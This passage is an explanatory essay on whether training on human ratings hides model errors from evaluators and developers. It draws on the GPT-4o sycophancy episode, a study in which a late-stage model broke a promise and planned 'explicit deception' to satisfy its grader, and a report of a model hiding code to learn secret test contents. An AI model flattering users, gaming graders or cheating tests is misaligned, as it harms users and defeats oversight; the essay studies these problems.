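In the largest comparison of recent models, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), the readers were AI models. The researchers collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models and gave weaker models progressively longer portions of them. They counted a trace as more legible if it helped the weaker models reach the right answer. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so a highly accurate model can still write legible traces.

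Roytburg and colleagues also found some evidence that more helpful traces were easier for weak models to verify in mathematics and logic, and less so on questions that depended on facts. We don't know whether people would benefit in the same way. Kirchner and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that they would, but those results came from short school problems, while some of the models in this comparison wrote traces averaging thousands of words or word pieces.

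Many users never see the full trace because the leading companies' models typically show only a summary with the answer. The ratings Bhambri and colleagues collected suggest that a summary is much easier to follow, but even a clear summary can leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong. Researchers could test for this by giving people right and wrong answers with either the trace or the summary, and comparing how many of the wrong ones they accepted.

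## Whether developers would notice that their evaluators are being misled

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers could see that evaluators were wrong because they already had the right answers. A company that is improving a product often has only the evaluators' verdicts. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer in this position may think a model is getting better when it has only become more convincing. That warning goes further than their results. Written out in steps, the argument is:

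1. People who evaluate AI outputs have blind spots.
2. Training a model on their verdicts moves more of its errors into those blind spots.
3. Developers decide whether a model has improved by asking evaluators who have similar blind spots.
4. A model can therefore seem to improve when it has not, and developers will not find out before the errors do harm.
5. The gap between how good a model seems and how good it is widens as models become more capable.

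Steps 1 and 2 are based on experiments. There is less evidence for the rest of the argument, which concerns how companies test models and what future models will be like.

### Evaluators with more time and better tools

Many of the evaluators who did badly had ten minutes or less for each answer. A company could instead hire specialists, let them take as long as they liked, and give them tools for searching texts and running code.

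Casper and colleagues agree that this would help. They divide RLHF's problems into "tractable" ones, which better practice could reduce, and "fundamental" ones, which nobody could fully solve without replacing RLHF. They class mistakes as tractable if they come from limited time, attention or care, or from missing information. The robotic hand that only seemed to grasp an object is an example of missing information, and the missing text in the question-answering experiment arguably is too.

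They list as a fundamental problem that people cannot judge difficult work well, even with full information and plenty of time. They cite the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which is weaker support than it sounds because the labelers did not have to read the whole text. A better example is the contractors who missed planted bugs after spending about fifty minutes on each answer.

More careful evaluators would probably have smaller blind spots, but they would still have some, and they would cost more. Companies often pay raters per item, which rewards haste, and Casper and colleagues note that people doing this kind of work increasingly use chatbots to do it for them. AI critics can make thorough review cheaper, though they also report errors that don't exist. But a company could reserve its best evaluators for checking whether a model has improved, which may take only a few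 hundred verdicts, while training a reward model can take tens of thousands.

### Fixing some problems and hiding others

Training on ratings also removes errors, so a developer who sees fewer of them may be seeing real progress. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the hidden errors matter more. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he compares RLHF to paying programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a software executive's dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting others. Engineers normally improve a technology by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it interferes with seeing what goes wrong.

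Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Wentworth treats trial and error as something that either works or fails. Ngo argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it could still move developers closer to success. Wentworth replied that companies will fix easily visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them. He therefore thought that alignment researchers add little by working on RLHF, even where it helps.

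The evidence in earlier sections fits Ngo's description better. In the selection example, one round of training with an evaluator that had a blind spot more than halved the number of wrong answers, but the evaluator caught a smaller share of those that remained. The number of errors that training fixes or hides depends on how closely the reward follows correctness.

Much current training uses rewards that closely track correctness. If a model is rewarded only when its program passes a full set of tests, as Wen and colleagues' comparison model was, a persuasive explanation does not increase its reward.

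Such checks exist mainly for mathematics, code and other tasks with a definite result, not for career advice or summaries of conflicting medical studies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) write that human feedback still plays a central role in the later stages of training, although developers now combine it with other material, such as examples generated from written principles. Checkable rewards therefore reduce the range of tasks to which the argument applies, but they don't cover many of the questions that ordinary users ask.

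### Tests with known answers

Developers also test finished models on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues discovered the problem this way, and a developer could do the same with gold labels for a sample of outputs.

With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. If a developer expected correctness to rise as much as approval, gold labels for about 160 answers from each version of the model would be enough to put the real change two standard errors below the expected one. A large company could easily afford that, even if each label took an expert an hour. A discrepancy of only two points would need about 5,000 labels per version, so a slow decline is much more expensive to detect.

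Wen and colleagues argue that developers usually catch a misleading metric by reading a few outputs, but that this check fails when the metric is human ratings, because an argument that persuades the raters may also persuade the developer who reads it. They say that they and their readers could be fooled too.

Their own paper unintentionally supports this. They mistook a largely genuine quotation for a fabricated one, and they did not know that their starting model chose the same letter for most questions. Their gold labels showed that accuracy had not improved, but did not reveal this pattern.

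A test with known answers also covers only what its designers thought to include. This limitation mattered in a well-documented case involving a commercial product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI updated the model regularly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained its models on a mixture of reward signals, which reflected whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's written principles, and liked by users. An update that April added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data.

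The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, including most of those that examined its behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily.

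OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations, and that employees set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, though a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI gave the model's good figures more weight than the impressions of a few testers and released it.

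The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. On Sunday night the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

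In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer account, published on 2 May, it said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift larger. OpenAI called this an early assessment. User feedback probably contributed, but we don't know how much, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal.

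The case is good evidence for the claim that developers rely on evaluators with the same blind spots. Thumbs ratings were part of both the training reward and the A/B test, so if users tend to reward flattery, the test will count flattery as an improvement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written principles had an entire section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had not turned that section into a measurement that could stop a release.

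The case gives much less support to the claim that developers will not find out in time. OpenAI missed the problem before release but recognised it within about three days, and some of its staff testers had noticed something wrong earlier. These human testers saw what the average ratings did not show, perhaps because they spent a long time with the model and knew how it was supposed to behave.

However, this fault was unusually easy to notice. Users can recognize absurd praise and post screenshots of it, but they don't know to complain when they have accepted a wrong answer. The update also concerned tone and agreement more than factual errors, and OpenAI published no gold labels or false positive rates for it, so we can't compare it directly with Wen and colleagues' results.

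OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests should catch another sycophantic update, but OpenAI would still depend on its testers sensing that something is wrong, and on its own willingness to act on their concerns, to catch a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

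### Errors that surface late or not at all

Users discover many errors themselves, for example when a program crashes or a customer finds that a new television lacks the promised resolution. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, ratings of the misleading assistant fell sharply once people learned the outcome. Such feedback corrects a developer's mistaken impression if users learn the outcome and report it.

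Milder sycophancy continued after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The company kept the March version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. It didn't release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. By then OpenAI had known about the problem for months, so the delay was more a choice than a failure to notice.

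OpenAI's failure to see the harm to some users is closer to what the argument predicts. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show that flattery caused the crises, and some of the conversations began before the April update.

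Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto tested whether user ratings would reveal this sort of harm. They had an AI model classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. All three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

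In the few conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average where users had made judgements or taken actions that did not reflect their own values. But the classifier often recognised the latter conversations by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. The contrast still makes sense, because people mark down an answer when they realise that it hurt them, and a person with a new false belief has not realised it.

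Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Users also rated whole conversations, so they may have liked something else about them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would discourage such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best from samples of different sizes. Picking from larger samples hardly changed the share of problematic answers. The reward model did not filter them out, though it also did not favour them as much as raw user ratings might suggest.

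Some harms take much longer to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's health over decades. No short laboratory test would have revealed the damage. The example shows that a popular product can cause such harm, but not how often AI models do.

### More capable models

Wen and colleagues warn that future AI systems might mislead us until we lose control of them without knowing it. Their experiment offers little direct support for this, because in each setting they compared one small model before and after training, not a weaker model with a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy exploits a weaker judge faster, but they varied the judge's strength, not the policy's.

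The gap could plausibly widen as a model surpasses its evaluators, because they would recognise a smaller share of its mistakes. But a more capable model also makes fewer mistakes, and can better critique other models. Suppose a future model is right 98% of the time and evaluators accept 90% of its wrong answers. They would accept fewer than 2 wrong answers per 100 answers, compared with more than 20 for the question-answering model before training. Approval would be a better guide to correctness than before, even though each error would be harder to catch. The danger would come mainly from the tasks people had come to trust the model with.

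The closest evidence on this step comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI. It examines "reward-seeking", the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about which behaviour earns reward from its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs in training. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

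The researchers therefore created disagreements. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain programming style and users preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents never described how AI models behaved, so there was no behaviour to imitate. The measure was

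$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R_1 - \text{logit}\,R_2, \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $R_1$ is the share of programs in a given style when the grader prefers it and users don't, and $R_2$ the share when users prefer it and the grader doesn't. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this method to four successive stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed much smaller changes, so the later stages had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and weaker or uncertain on the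 other two.

In another test, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its task.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
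|---|---|---|
| Early stage of training | 40% | 24% |
| Late stage of training | 87% | 9% |

The late-stage model already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The larger change is the drop to 9%, even though, according to those documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In one run that the researchers picked as an illustration, the model wrote in its reasoning that leadership condemned broken promises, that unit tests would decide the grade, and that its own plan was "explicit deception".

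This makes a good test result less reassuring for developers. A model may behave honestly in an honesty test because it has learned that graders reward honesty, and it could behave differently where it has learned that they don't. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, so replacing human ratings with automatic checks does not remove the concern.

The experiment included no human evaluators, so it does not show that people accept more wrong answers from later stages. It covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Capability and the amount of training increased together, so either could explain the trend. Because these stages had no safety training, the figures do not describe a finished product.

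Outside testers catch some capable models exploiting their tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that assesses AI models. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. Its cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that test setup, and the rate counts only the cheating METR detected.
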